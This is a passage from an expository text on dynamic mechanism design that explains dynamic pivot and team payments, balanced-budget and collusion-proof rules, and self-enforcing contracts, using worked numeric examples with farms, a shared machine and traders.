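An early solution came from Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2012), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, a paper they first presented in 2006. One of their examples is a taxi dispatcher who wants to send the right cab to each customer, while drivers may lie about where they are to get more fares. In each period, every member reports its current situation. The organizer takes the decision that is best for the group's whole future according to the reports, and pays member i

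T_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a_t),

where a_t is the decision in period t and v_j(a_t) is its value to member j in that period. This is the dynamic team payment. As with any Groves payment, a member ends up with the group's total value, here over the whole future, so a false report can only cost it money if the others are honest.

The argument requires all members to have the same discount factor, because an impatient driver would put less weight on the coming months than the plan does. The organizer also has to know the probability of each possible change in each member's situation.

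The drawback is that, with n members, the organizer pays out n − 1 times the value of the decisions. The three farms would receive an average of 18 a month from outside the group for decisions worth 9.

The organizer can recover money with a fee, as long as members can't influence their own fees. Members can influence the fee if the organizer recalculates it each period from what the others could obtain without them, because the group's current situation depends partly on their earlier reports. A member could lie today to worsen the others' prospects, and then pay a smaller fee later.

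Cavallo and colleagues avoided this by fixing the fee at the start, at the average amount the others expect to gain per period under the group's plan. The payments and fees then cancel out on average, but a member may later regret joining. In their example, one member earns 0.4 a period, and another has an equal chance of earning 0 in every later period or 1 in every later period. The first member receives whatever the second earns and pays a fee of 0.5. If the second earns nothing, the first gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 a period and would rather leave. Members can safely sign up again only when the group returns to a known position that doesn't depend on anyone's reports, as in a system that starts from the same state every morning.

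### The dynamic pivot payment

Bergemann and Välimäki found a charge that takes account of the current situation without rewarding this kind of steering. Let θ_t stand for everything the members know in period t. W(θ_t) is the largest total value that the whole group can expect from then on, in present terms. W_−i(θ_t) is the largest total that everyone except i could expect if the group planned only for them. Member i's marginal contribution is the difference between the two:

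M_i(θ_t) = W(θ_t) − W_−i(θ_t).

The part of this contribution that belongs to the current period is the flow marginal contribution:

m_i(θ_t) = M_i(θ_t) − δ E[M_i(θ_{t+1})].

The dynamic pivot mechanism charges each member its value from the current decision minus m_i, so that the member keeps exactly m_i each period. Let a* be the efficient decision for the whole group and a*_−i the best decision for the others. Then the payment is

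p_i = Σ_{j≠i} [v_j(a*_−i) − v_j(a*)] + δ (W_−i(θ_{t+1} | a*_−i) − W_−i(θ_{t+1} | a*)).

The first part is the ordinary pivot payment for this period. The second part, the continuation term, is the loss in the others' future prospects from choosing a* instead of a*_−i. It is zero if today's decision does not affect later periods. In the two-month contract, the high farm that forces the repair pays 12 under the first part and 10.8 under the second.

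Since a*_−i is the best decision for the others, the payment can be rewritten as

p_i = W_−i(θ_t) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*) − δ W_−i(θ_{t+1} | a*).

When the payments are added up over time, each later W_−i appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. On average, the member pays what the others could have had from today onwards, minus what they actually get. A member who damages the others' prospects pays for the damage immediately, which offsets the resulting savings on later charges. The rule is therefore a team payment with a fee that the member can no longer influence.

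### Waiting for a shared machine

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the rule with users who take turns at a facility that can finish one job per period. Suppose three users have jobs worth 10, 6 and 2, and δ = 0.9. The efficient order is from the most valuable job to the least valuable.

| User | Period | Payment when served | Payoff, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 | 5.22 |
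| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.62 |

Without the first user, the other two jobs would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8. With that user ahead of them, both jobs wait one more period and are worth 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02. The first user pays the difference, 0.78. If there were only one slot, the first user would pay 6, because the job worth 6 would never be served. The second user delays only the last job and pays 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

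If the user whose job is worth 6 claims it is worth 11, that job goes first and the user pays 1.18 for delaying the other two. The user's payoff is then 4.82 instead of 5.22. This loss of 0.40 equals the group's loss from the wrong order.

A separate second-price auction each period would not work. If the others bid honestly, the user with the job worth 10 would pay 6 in the first auction and gain 4. If that user instead waited until the other two had finished, it could use the facility for free in the third period, which is worth 8.1 today. A supplement by Bergemann and Välimäki shows that a dynamic version of an ascending auction produces the efficient order in this example, but becomes inefficient when the example is changed slightly.

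In this example, users know the value of their jobs from the start, but the rule also works when members learn how much they value something by using it. Suppose member A gains 0.5 a month from a machine. Member B has a 40% chance of gaining 1 a month and otherwise gains nothing, and can find out which only by trying the machine for a month. B's expected gain this month is 0.4, which is less than A's. But letting B try first is worth 6.7 over time, while letting A use the machine forever is worth 5.

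In a case like this, the member with the machine pays (1 − δ)W_−i each month and the others pay nothing. B pays 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so it expects to lose 0.1 in the first month but takes part because of what it may gain in later months. The price doesn't depend on what B learns, so B has no reason to hide good news.

If member C joins with the same prospects as B, B's price rises to 0.67, although neither A nor C expects to gain more than 0.5 this month. Without B, C could try the machine, and it could go back to A if that didn't work out. B also pays for delaying that option.

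### What the rule guarantees

The dynamic pivot mechanism is periodic ex post truthful, meaning that after any history, honest reporting is best for each participant if the others are also honest. The one-off pivot payment doesn't require the others to be honest because it is truthful in dominant strategies.

*Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Cavallo, 2008) explains why the stronger guarantee fails when periods are linked. If one member's lie is about to lead the group into a decision that harms its future, another member may gain by telling a second lie to restore the right decision. In a single decision, the payment and the decision use the same false report, so the other members can treat it as true. In a linked problem, later payments depend on later reports, which may reflect the liar's true situation.

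The rule also ensures that, after any history, no member gains by leaving permanently. In the model, a member i who leaves still gets the value that the remaining group's decisions have for i. Staying gives i a payoff of W − W_−i. The whole group could always copy the plan that the others would follow without i, so this payoff is at least what i would get by leaving.

This guarantee applies to the farms only if a farm that leaves is still billed for its share of 10, because the usual pivot payment counts that share as paid. A low farm then expects −3.5 this month if it takes part. If it leaves, it expects −4.5, because its neighbours would repair three months in four and it would still lose 6 each time.

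If leaving means no water and no bill, a low farm still prefers to stay when values change every month. It expects to lose 3.5 this month and gain 2 in each later month, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 14.5 in total. A farm that expects to be low forever would leave, because staying would lose it 3.5 every month.

Suppose instead that a farm can leave, pay nothing and still benefit when the other two repair the pump at their own expense. The rule can still guarantee participation, but only by charging each farm the part of the 30 that the other two farms' benefits don't cover. When two farms have high benefits, each of them pays 6 and the third pays nothing. When all three have high benefits, nobody pays. An outsider would have to cover the rest of the repair bills, which averages 10.5 a month, while the decisions are worth an average of only 9.

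Other payment schedules give the same incentives. For example, the first user of the facility could pay 0.78 today or 0.87 next period. Bergemann and Välimäki rule out such delays with an "efficient exit" condition, under which a member neither pays nor receives money once it can no longer affect any decision. They prove that the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient rule that meets this condition, is periodic ex post truthful and gives every member a reason to stay after every history.

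The proof assumes "diverse preferences", meaning it must be possible for a member to have permanently lost interest in every decision, and also possible for a member to care about one particular decision today and nothing afterwards. Because of efficient exit, the organizer can't collect from the second kind of member later, so the price that member pays today must equal the pivot payment. A higher price would drive some of these members away, and a lower one would tempt others to lie.

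Without the conditions on exit and participation, many rules remain, but they have the same form. Cavallo defined dynamic Groves payments as those whose expected total for member i is the value the others get from now on, minus an amount that i's reports can't affect. Setting that amount to zero gives the team payment, and setting it to W_−i gives the dynamic pivot payment.

Cavallo proved that, when members' situations can be of any kind, a rule is efficient and periodic ex post truthful if and only if it uses dynamic Groves payments. The proof considers rules whose payments depend only on current reports. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (Yoon, 2020) shows that the result also holds for many narrower sets of situations. One sufficient condition is that members' information can vary continuously and each member's total value is a bounded, convex function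 of it. These theorems extend the uniqueness results for a single decision and are just as restrictive for a designer who wants to balance the budget.

### Surplus and deficit

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, covers the dynamic pivot mechanism and Athey and Segal's rule, whose budget balances in every period. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, the budget balance depends on whether members compete for something or need each other to produce it.

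When members compete, the rule runs a surplus or breaks even, because the others could do at least as well without any given member. The three users of the facility pay a total of 0.96 in today's terms, out of a value of 17.02. Payments can be much larger when members want the same thing repeatedly. In Cavallo's simulations of repeated allocations of one item, members kept only 10 to 20% of the value on average and paid out the rest.

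The rule runs a deficit when a member's departure takes away options from the others. Yoon studied a seller with one perishable good to sell in each period and a buyer who may want it. Neither can trade without the other, so each receives the full gain from the trade, as in Vickrey's scheme with one seller and one buyer. If the good is worth θ_s to the seller and a larger amount θ_b to the buyer, the organizer loses θ_b − θ_s every time they trade. Bergemann and Välimäki's proof of a surplus assumes that any decision remains possible without the absent member, which is not true here.

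Yoon's solution is to charge the buyer and the seller a fixed fee each when they join. Suppose there are two periods with no discounting, and both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent across periods. The average deficit is 1/6 per period, or 1/3 in total. When they join, the buyer and seller know only their first-period values. Even a seller who is certain not to trade in the first period expects to gain 1/6 in the second, so each side will pay a fee of 1/6. The fees cover the deficit on average, though the organizer may still gain or lose money in any particular case. After paying the fee, neither side has a reason to leave, because it cannot make a loss in any later period.

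If values never change, this solution fails. A seller who values the good at 1 knows it will never trade, so it would refuse to pay any fee. The 1/3 then has to come from outside.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how long the relationship lasts and how patient the members are. Yoon considers values that are either 0 or 1 and stay the same from one period to the next with probability α. With only two periods, fees can cover the deficit only if α is at most 1/2. With an unlimited number of periods, the condition is

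δ ≥ 1/(3 − 2α).

For α = 0.9, δ must be at least 0.83, and for α = 0.99, at least 0.98. More generally, Yoon proves that fees are enough for sufficiently patient traders if each trader's value can eventually move from any level to any other and does not follow a fixed cycle. Fees can't be enough under the diverse preferences that Bergemann and Välimäki use to prove uniqueness, because a buyer who has lost interest forever will not pay to join.

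The same approach can return a surplus. If the three farms have new values every month, an organizer who knows the odds can pay each farm 1 a month, whatever it reports. This would return the 3 a month that the pivot payment collects on average, without giving any farm a new reason to lie. The organizer would gain 5 in a month with exactly one high farm and lose 3 in any other month, so it would need an outside reserve, as with Bailey's rebate.

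Cavallo's 2008 paper gives a rebate that never causes a deficit, for problems where one member at a time uses a shared item, such as a mobile clinic that a city sends to a different neighbourhood each week. Over time, each of the n members receives 1/n of what the dynamic pivot payments would have collected without that member. The rebate works because a member who isn't using the item has no effect on who is, so the organizer can observe what would happen without that member. For the member using the item, the organizer instead uses the average amount per period that the others would be expected to pay if that member were absent.

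With only three users, the rebates in the scheduling example return 0.33 of the 0.96 collected. In Cavallo's simulations of repeated allocation, rebates typically returned nearly all of the money collected.

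## Balanced budgets when months are linked

Rebates can shrink the surplus of the dynamic pivot payment, but they don't eliminate it in every period. The expected-externality mechanism balances exactly for a single decision because it pays each member the average effect of its report on the others, and the others fund that payment. Athey and Segal looked for a version that works when decisions are linked. Reusing the single-decision payment fails because members learn about one another over time, and a member who knows more than the averages reflect can time a lie to exploit the payment.

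### How a buyer exploits an outdated average

In their example, a seller and a buyer trade in two periods. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and θ₂ in the second, where θ₂ lies between 0 and 2. The buyer learns θ₂ only after the first period. Supplying x units costs the seller x²/(2θ₁) in either period, where θ₁ is the seller's productivity, a number between 0 and 1 that the seller knows from the start. The efficient quantities are θ₁ in the first period and θ₁θ₂ in the second.

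Suppose all values in these ranges are equally likely and nothing limits the quantity. If θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 1.5, they should trade 0.8 units and then 1.2 units, which cost the seller 0.4 and 0.9.

The first trade reveals the seller's productivity to the buyer, but the expected-externality mechanism still bases the buyer's payment on the average cost over all possible sellers. A buyer who reports a value of r per unit pays (1 + r²)/4, of which r²/4 is for the second period. Suppose the seller's productivity is 0.8 and each unit is worth 1.5 to the buyer, who receives 0.8r units in the second period. The buyer gains 1.24 in that period by reporting honestly and 1.40 by reporting 2. The false report raises trade to 1.6 units and lowers the period's surplus from 0.9 to 0.8. If the seller's productivity is 0.2 instead, the buyer does best to report 0.6, and they trade too little.

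The organizer could instead charge the buyer the seller's actual cost, calculated from the seller's report, and pass the money to the seller. The buyer would then report honestly, but the seller would not. The seller's incentive payment already equals the buyer's expected benefit, so also covering its costs gives it a reason to sell too much. A seller with productivity 0.8 would claim 1, which raises its expected payoff from 1.87 to 2.04.

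### Paying for changes in expectations

Athey and Segal charge the buyer only for the change that its report makes to the seller's expected cost. With θ₁ = 0.8, the seller's expected cost over both periods is 0.93 before the buyer reports. A report of 1.5 raises it to 1.30, so the buyer's incentive payment is −0.37, meaning that it pays the seller 0.37. A report of 0.5 would lower the cost to 0.50 and earn the buyer 0.43. In general, the buyer's incentive payment is

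−½ θ₁ (θ₂² − 4/3),

where 4/3 is the average of θ₂². The buyer can't influence the 4/3, so it faces the seller's true cost and does best to be honest. The seller can influence θ₁ by lying, but an honest buyer's payment averages zero whatever θ₁ the seller reports. The seller can therefore be on the other side of this payment without gaining a new reason to lie.

The seller is paid the change its report makes to the buyer's expected benefit. That benefit rises from 1.17 to 1.87, so the seller receives 0.70. Together with the 0.37 from the buyer, the seller gets 1.07 for goods that cost it 1.30. A fixed payment can correct this shortfall without affecting anyone's report. If the buyer also pays 0.875 at the start, each side's expected gain, before it learns its own information, is 0.29.

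The balanced team mechanism, which Athey and Segal published in 2013, extends this to any number of members and periods. In each period, member i's incentive payment γ_i is the change that its new report makes to the others' expected payoffs from then on, in present terms, given everyone's previous reports. The other members share the cost equally, so member i receives

T_i = γ_i − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} γ_j.

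The others' expected payoffs change over time because of i's reports and the others' own new information. If the others are honest, the changes from their own information average zero. On average, then, i's incentive payments add up to the others' total payoff minus what they expected at the start, which i can't affect. Together with i's own payoff, this gives i the group's total payoff minus a constant, so i wants what is best for the group. Its share of the others' incentive payments averages zero whatever it reports.

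When the three farms have new values every month, this mechanism is the same as the expected-externality mechanism. The incentive payments are +1 and −1 instead of 7 and 5 because they are measured relative to the 6 a month that a farm's two neighbours together expect, but the final transfers are the same.

The mechanism relies on private values, meaning that each member can work out its payoff from public decisions and its own information. It also relies on independent types, meaning that one member's private information affects what another will learn only through public decisions. The organizer has to know each member's starting type, because the first change is measured from that type.

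Athey and Segal's 2007 draft also covers actions that others can't observe. Suppose the buyer can secretly buy equipment between the two periods that makes θ₂ equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. This raises the average of θ₂² to 7/3 and, with θ₁ = 0.8, raises the expected surplus by 0.4. If the organizer recommends the purchase, it uses 7/3 instead of 4/3 in the buyer's payment. A buyer who follows the recommendation expects a second-period benefit of 1.87 and a payment of zero. A buyer who ignores it expects a benefit of 1.07 and receives 0.40 on average, for a total of 1.47. The buyer therefore gains from the purchase exactly when the equipment costs less than 0.4, which is also when the purchase is efficient.

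### Blue, Red and Green

Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, argues that honesty under the balanced team mechanism is fragile in groups of three or more. In Csóka's simplest example, Blue and Red are each equally likely to turn out HIGH or LOW, and the group then makes a yes-or-no decision. A "yes" is worth 4 to each of them who is HIGH and 1 to each who is LOW, and it costs Green 6, so it is efficient only if both are HIGH. Green has no private information, and any other members only help to fund the payments. Blue and Red each report their chance of being HIGH twice, the second time after learning whether they are. If both are honest, the group says yes a quarter of the time, and Blue and Red each have an expected value of 1.

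Blue's report affects Red's possible gain of 4 and Green's loss of 6, so Blue's incentive payment is

2 × (Red's last report) × (Blue's last report − Blue's new report).

Suppose both claim in the first round that their chance has fallen from 1/2 to 0. Each earns 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5 for making the costly "yes" look less likely. In the second round, both claim to be HIGH for certain. They should now pay for making a "yes" certain, but each payment uses the other's last report, which was 0, so both pay nothing. The group says yes, which is worth an average of 2.5 to each of them. In a group of n members, each ends up with

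3 − 1/(2(n − 1)),

or 2.75 in a group of three and nearly 3 in a large one. In a group of three, Green's expected loss rises from 1.5 to 6.5. With more rounds, Blue and Red can keep alternating between 0 and 1. Each drop from 1 to 0 earns each of them an incentive payment of 2, and each rise from 0 to 1 costs nothing.

Blue has a reason to lie even without an agreement with Red. Suppose Red reports 0 in the first round and Blue claims to be HIGH in the second. If Red's 0 was honest, Red will report 0 again, the group will say no, and Blue's claim makes no difference. If Red was lying and now claims to be HIGH, Blue gets a "yes" worth at least 1. Claiming to be HIGH never does worse than honesty and sometimes does better, so honesty is weakly dominated. Honest reporting by everyone is still an equilibrium, but only because each member is certain that the others' last reports were true.

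The problem can arise even without reports of exactly 0. Csóka gives a four-round example in which every chance before the last round lies between 10% and 90%, and heavy penalties force honesty in some rounds. Blue still does best by reversing its first report, and Red does best by answering with the opposite of Blue's report. Their incentive payments then average 18 and 12, compared with zero under honesty, in a game where a "yes" is worth 84 or 104 to each.

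The trading example doesn't have this weakness because it has only two members. *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (Csóka and Viczián, 2026) notes that every equilibrium of the balanced team mechanism is efficient with two members, but generally not with three or more. With two, each member funds the other's whole incentive payment, so the two have no third party to take money from.

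Three farms can have the same problem in a single month. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) uses the same net values of +10 and −6. Suppose one farm is low, another is high, and both report high under the expected-externality mechanism. If the third farm is low, the pair's combined payoff rises from 1 to 6, and the third farm's falls from −1 to −8. If the third farm is high, the pair's payoff rises from 3 to 4. The high farm can pay the low one for its false report.

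### Updating one report at a time

Csóka's repair makes two changes. First, the organizer processes the reports in order and measures each one's effect given the reports already processed. Second, each member pays for its own gain from a report, or receives compensation for its own loss, instead of sharing the total equally with the others.

Suppose farms 1 and 2 are low and farm 3 is high. Before anyone reports, each farm expects 3.

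| Report | Effect on the other farms' expected payoffs | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Farm 1: low | Farms 2 and 3 each fall from 3 to 2.5 | Farm 1 pays 0.5 to each |
| Farm 2: low | Farm 1 rises from −1.5 to 0; farm 3 falls from 2.5 to 0 | Farm 1 pays 1.5 to farm 2; farm 2 pays 2.5 to farm 3 |
| Farm 3: high | None | None |

In total, farm 1 pays 2.5, farm 2 pays 0.5 and farm 3 receives 3. The organizer can remove the effect of the order by averaging the payments over all possible orders. The two low farms then pay 3 each, and the high farm, which doesn't get its repair, receives 6. In a month with two high farms, each pays 1 to the low farm.

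The next table shows an honest farm's payoff, averaged over its own two possible values, for each combination of reports from its neighbours.

| Neighbours' reports | Expected-externality mechanism | One report at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1 | 3 |
| One high, one low | 5 | 3 |
| Both low | 1 | 3 |

With the repair, an honest farm expects 3 whatever its neighbours report. The pact between a low and a high farm now loses money, because their combined payoff falls from 3 to 2 if the third farm is low and from 5 to 4 if it is high. The repair also protects Green. If Blue and Red report 0 and then 1, Green receives 4.5 for the increased chance of a "yes", and Blue and Red get 0.5 between them instead of the 2 they would expect if they reported honestly.

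The guarantee applies before a farm learns its value. A farm that knows its value is low still expects a payoff of −2.5 this month, the same as under the expected-externality mechanism, so the repair doesn't solve the participation problem.

Csóka and Viczián prove that when members have only private information, the version averaged over all orders has the lowest total variance of payoffs among balanced rules with this kind of guarantee. For the farms, the standard deviation of a farm's monthly payoff is 5.7, compared with 6.5 under the expected-externality mechanism. But the payments vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 1.2, which could matter to a farm with little cash.

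### Guaranteed payoffs and collusion

Csóka calls honest reporting an efficient equilibrium with guaranteed expected payoffs if it meets two conditions. First, each honest member i can expect at least a fixed amount C_i, whatever the others do. Second, these amounts add up to the highest total payoff the group can expect. For the farms, the guarantees add up to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

The repaired rule meets the first condition because an honest member's expected payoff, including payments so far, never changes on average. The member's own new information raises the expectation as much as it lowers it on average, and whenever someone else's report changes the expectation, a payment cancels the change. The organizer must process the reports one at a time. If it measured every report against last month's reports, as the balanced team mechanism does, the separate changes might not add up to the true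 change, and Blue and Red profit from that difference.

The two conditions make collusion unprofitable. If some members agree to lie, each honest outsider still expects at least its guarantee. The whole group can't expect more than the sum of all the guarantees, so the colluding members together can't expect more than the sum of their own guarantees, which they would get by being honest. Side payments among them don't change their total.

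The conditions also rule out inefficient equilibria. In any equilibrium, each member expects at least C_i, because it could guarantee itself that much by being honest. Since the total can't exceed the sum of the guarantees, everyone gets exactly C_i and the group decides efficiently. Under the expected-externality mechanism, it was also an equilibrium for all three farms to claim to be high every month and keep 2 each. The repaired rule removes this equilibrium, because any farm could get 3 by being honest. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) defines the concept for games without payments, where it must be impossible to improve the guaranteed outcome for one player without harming another.

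Csóka, Liu and colleagues, in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, develop the repair into a full mechanism for linked decisions. Its guarantees still hold when members take private actions and when they observe each other's true past types. The paper also shows that the balanced team mechanism and the dynamic pivot mechanism may both have only inefficient equilibria once players rule out weakly dominated strategies.

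This criticism is less serious for groups that always have a single efficient decision, as the farms do. Csóka's 2026 paper proves that for such groups, honesty under the expected-externality mechanism survives repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. When decisions are linked, honesty can fail this test even if there is always a single efficient decision. The test also relies on members reasoning several steps ahead, and many players in experiments with the pivot payment didn't find even a dominant strategy. Collusion is probably the bigger practical concern, because it takes only a conversation between two members, and groups in the Innsbruck experiment colluded when they could talk.

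The repaired rule also needs a weaker assumption than independent types, namely that nobody else knows a member's new information before that member reports it. Csóka argues that independence is a much stronger assumption over time than in a single auction, because it implies that no member can credibly reveal anything about its own past.

### Private starting types

The repaired rule still calculates its first payments from publicly known starting types. The farms would have to agree, for instance, that each has an even chance of being high. In *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, Csóka (2025) drops this requirement by having members report their starting types as well, but the guarantees are lower.

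In one example, three people compete for an object. The first person's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 14, the second's anywhere between 5 and 11, and the third's is exactly 8. At the start, each knows only their own range. They report these ranges, learn their values and then report those. The rule guarantees each person the payoff they would expect if everyone had the same range as them and the object went to the person with the highest value. The guarantees are 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, a total of 9.50, while efficient decisions would produce an expected 9.94. No one will settle for less than their guarantee, so the expected total is at least 9.50 in any equilibrium, although Csóka doesn't predict that people will report their ranges honestly.

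The same paper also gives a version without money for decisions that repeat many times. Members transfer points to each other and lose access to the object if they overdraw an account. The guarantee is lower in this version. After 10,000 rounds, the first person's guarantee is still about a quarter below 3.67 a round, though the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Another approach is to have members back their claims with their own money. In *Efficient Teamwork*, first written in 2006, Csóka considers a contractor with a 50% chance of finishing a job early, which is worth $10 more to the customer than finishing late. If the contractor asks for $20 and just states these odds, the customer has to assume that the job will be late. If it asks for $25 for finishing early and $15 for finishing late, the customer is equally well off either way and doesn't need to know the odds.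 The contractor averages $20 if its claim is true and less if it exaggerated. With several contractors, the organizer picks the combination of offers that guarantees it the most. Csóka proved that this is fully efficient in two special cases: when competition is perfect, and when the contractors know each other's starting types but the organizer doesn't.

### When one member's information affects another's value

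All these rules assume that a member's value depends only on its own information. Suppose that farm A has secretly tested the water the pump would deliver. The repair is worth a net 10 to A. If the water is clean, the repair is also worth 4 to each of A's two neighbours, and if it is salty, each neighbour loses 8. With salty water, the repair is inefficient because its total value is −6. But a Groves payment credits A with the neighbours' benefit as calculated from A's own report, so A could falsely claim the water is clean and gain 10 + 8 = 18.

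For a single decision with independent information, efficiency is generally impossible in such cases unless the information is simple enough. *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016) avoids this problem by paying members a period late, an idea that Claudio Mezzetti introduced for single decisions in 2004. By then the neighbours have seen their crops and report what they actually gained or lost. If A lied about salty water, it is credited with −16 and ends up with −6, so it would have done better by being honest. The organizer divides the payment by δ to make up for the delay.

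To balance the budget, each member also pays back a share of the total payoff that the reports predicted, adjusted by balanced incentive payments like those of Athey and Segal. The budget balances in every period if everyone is honest, but after a lie the actual total can differ from the predicted one, and money then enters or leaves the group. The rule also depends on the neighbours reporting their losses accurately. Their reports affect only other members' payments, so they have no financial reason to lie or to be careful.

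He and Li assume that members' information is independent. *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations* (Liu, 2018) studies information that is correlated over time and makes payments depend on the history of reports. In the pump example, if salty water this month makes a bad harvest next door likely next month, the neighbour's later report is evidence about A's earlier one. A payment tied to that later report can therefore punish a lie on average, as the bets between neighbouring farms with similar values do.

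## Groups that must enforce the payments themselves

The payment rules described so far need someone who can collect the money, such as a water board that adds charges to each farm's bill. Without a collector, a farm can refuse to pay what it owes, and the worst its neighbours can do is stop cooperating. A farm will therefore pay only if continued cooperation in later months is worth more to it than the money it would save by refusing today.

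### How much patience the farms need

Suppose the farms use the expected-externality payments, and cooperation ends for good the first time anyone refuses to pay. Each farm expects 3 a month while the arrangement lasts, so all the months after this one are worth

3δ / (1 − δ)

today. A farm's worst month is one in which it is low and both neighbours are high. It loses 6 on the repair and owes 2 to its neighbours, a total loss of 8. If it can walk away after hearing all the reports, it stays only if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 8, so δ must be at least 8/11, or about 0.73.

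If a farm can leave only before anyone reports, it must decide knowing its own value but not its neighbours'. A low farm then expects to lose 2.5, and a δ of 5/11, or about 0.45, is enough to keep it. If the farms instead hire a contractor who repairs the pump on credit and bills them afterwards, a farm can take the water and refuse to pay. The low farm in the worst month would save 12 by refusing, so δ must be at least 0.8.

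Other balanced rules need different amounts of patience. The table gives the smallest δ that works for each of three rules, including the one under which two high farms each pay 3 to an outvoted low neighbour.

| Rule | Farms can leave before reports | Farms can leave after reports | Farms can take the water and not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, equal shares | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected-externality payments | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
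| Compensation for an outvoted farm | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

With compensation, no farm loses money in any month, so even a very impatient farm has no reason to leave. But a high farm's bill rises to 13, which makes refusing to pay more tempting once the water has arrived.

No efficient rule can do better than the vote in the last column. The farms' bills must add up to 30, while their futures add up to 9δ/(1 − δ). If δ is below 10/13, the futures total less than 30, so at least one farm owes more than it stands to lose. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) found that employment contracts can likewise enforce themselves if continuing them creates enough total surplus, which the parties can then divide in any way. Halac (2012) notes that the value of the relationship limits the payments each side can credibly promise, and studies what happens when the parties don't know that value.

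All these thresholds assume that the neighbours stop. If they carry on without the farm and can't cut off its water, the farm gets the same 3 a month from free repairs as from staying, so it won't pay, however patient it is.

### When low values last

A farm that knew its value would always be low would leave, however patient it was, as under the dynamic pivot payment. Athey and Segal therefore limit how long values can persist. Their theorem on self-enforcement proves that a group can carry out the balanced payments without an outside enforcer if its members are patient enough and their information follows an "ergodic finite Markov chain". In such a chain, there are finitely many possible situations, the odds for next month depend only on this month's situation, and the starting point stops mattering in the long run.

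In their 2007 draft, Athey and Segal also assume independent types, private values and a positive average surplus. Every member must be able to opt out, and a member must get zero if all the others do. The members report, decide and pay each month, and if anyone takes the wrong public action or withholds a payment, everyone opts out for good. The payments already deter lies, which nobody can see, so the threat of everyone opting out only has to deter violations that everyone can see. Fixed side payments divide the surplus equally, so that every member has a lot of future surplus to lose.

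Patience helps because the worth of continued cooperation grows without limit as δ approaches 1, while the balanced payments stay bounded. These payments reflect changes in expected payoffs over the whole future, so without the limit on persistence they could also grow as members care more about later months. Suppose a farm's value stays the same from one month to the next with probability 0.9. The effect of today's value on the odds of later values shrinks by a fifth each month, so over all time it adds up to at most five times the effect on today.

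The proof gives an explicit level of patience that is sufficient but far higher than necessary. For three farms with new values every month, that level is a δ of about 0.97, compared with the 0.80 or less found above.

### Trading with and without a bank

Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, studied a buyer and a seller who can trade one perishable good each period, with new valuations each time. They required a periodic ex post truthful rule, under which each trader does best to report honestly even if they know the other's current valuation. Whether the two can trade efficiently then depends on who absorbs any difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

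With a bank that covers any imbalance and breaks even on average, a δ of 1/2 is enough. Suppose both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average gain from efficient trade is 1/6 a period. The bank gives each trader the full gain whenever they trade and charges each a fee of 1/12 every period. A trader who gets nothing this period must still pay 1/12, and expects to earn 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 in each later period. Paying is worthwhile if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same for other distributions of valuations, because the fee and the expected profit in each later period are each always half the average gain.

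No real bank could promise this, because the balance changes at random and eventually passes any limit. Without a bank, the pair can't trade efficiently no matter how patient they are. For many patterns of valuations, they can do no better than fix one price forever and trade whenever both accept it. With evenly spread valuations, the best fixed price captures 75% of the possible gains.

A credit line with a limit recovers most of the remaining gains. The pair trade efficiently while the balance is well within its bounds. Near the lower bound they trade inefficiently to build up the balance, and near the upper bound they skip trading and withdraw money. In the same example, this captures 90.1% of the possible gains at δ = 0.67 and 98.9% at δ = 0.95. A more finely tuned version reaches 100%, but needs a δ of at least 0.93.

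Athey and Miller point out that patient traders who accept truthfulness in the Bayesian sense can trade efficiently without a bank, with a budget that balances exactly in every period. Traders therefore need the bank to keep the rule truthful when they learn too much about each other. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) treats the bank as a party that must want to take part, and derives exact conditions for efficient trade with and without one.

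### Promises in place of money

A group can also reward honesty with promises about later decisions. If the farms had no cash beyond their shares of the bill, they could compensate an outvoted farm by repairing the pump in a later month when only that farm has a high value for the repair. Each such repair gives the farm 10 and costs its neighbours 12, so the group loses 2 each time.

Patient groups can avoid nearly all of this loss under the right conditions. A "folk theorem" gives conditions under which repetition makes any feasible payoffs possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves one for players who see only a public outcome that imperfectly signals what each of them did, and applies it to partnerships and mechanism design, among other cases.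 Patient players need only a small change in each later period to make up a given reward, so their decisions can stay close to the efficient ones.

When members do have cash, the arrangement can be much simpler. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that the best self-enforced contract between an employer and a worker often has the same terms in every period. Each period's reward can go into that period's pay instead of being carried forward as a promise. However, pay can't vary by more than the relationship is worth. If only the worker knows how hard the work is each day, the best contract may therefore demand the same inefficient level of effort on easy and hard days.

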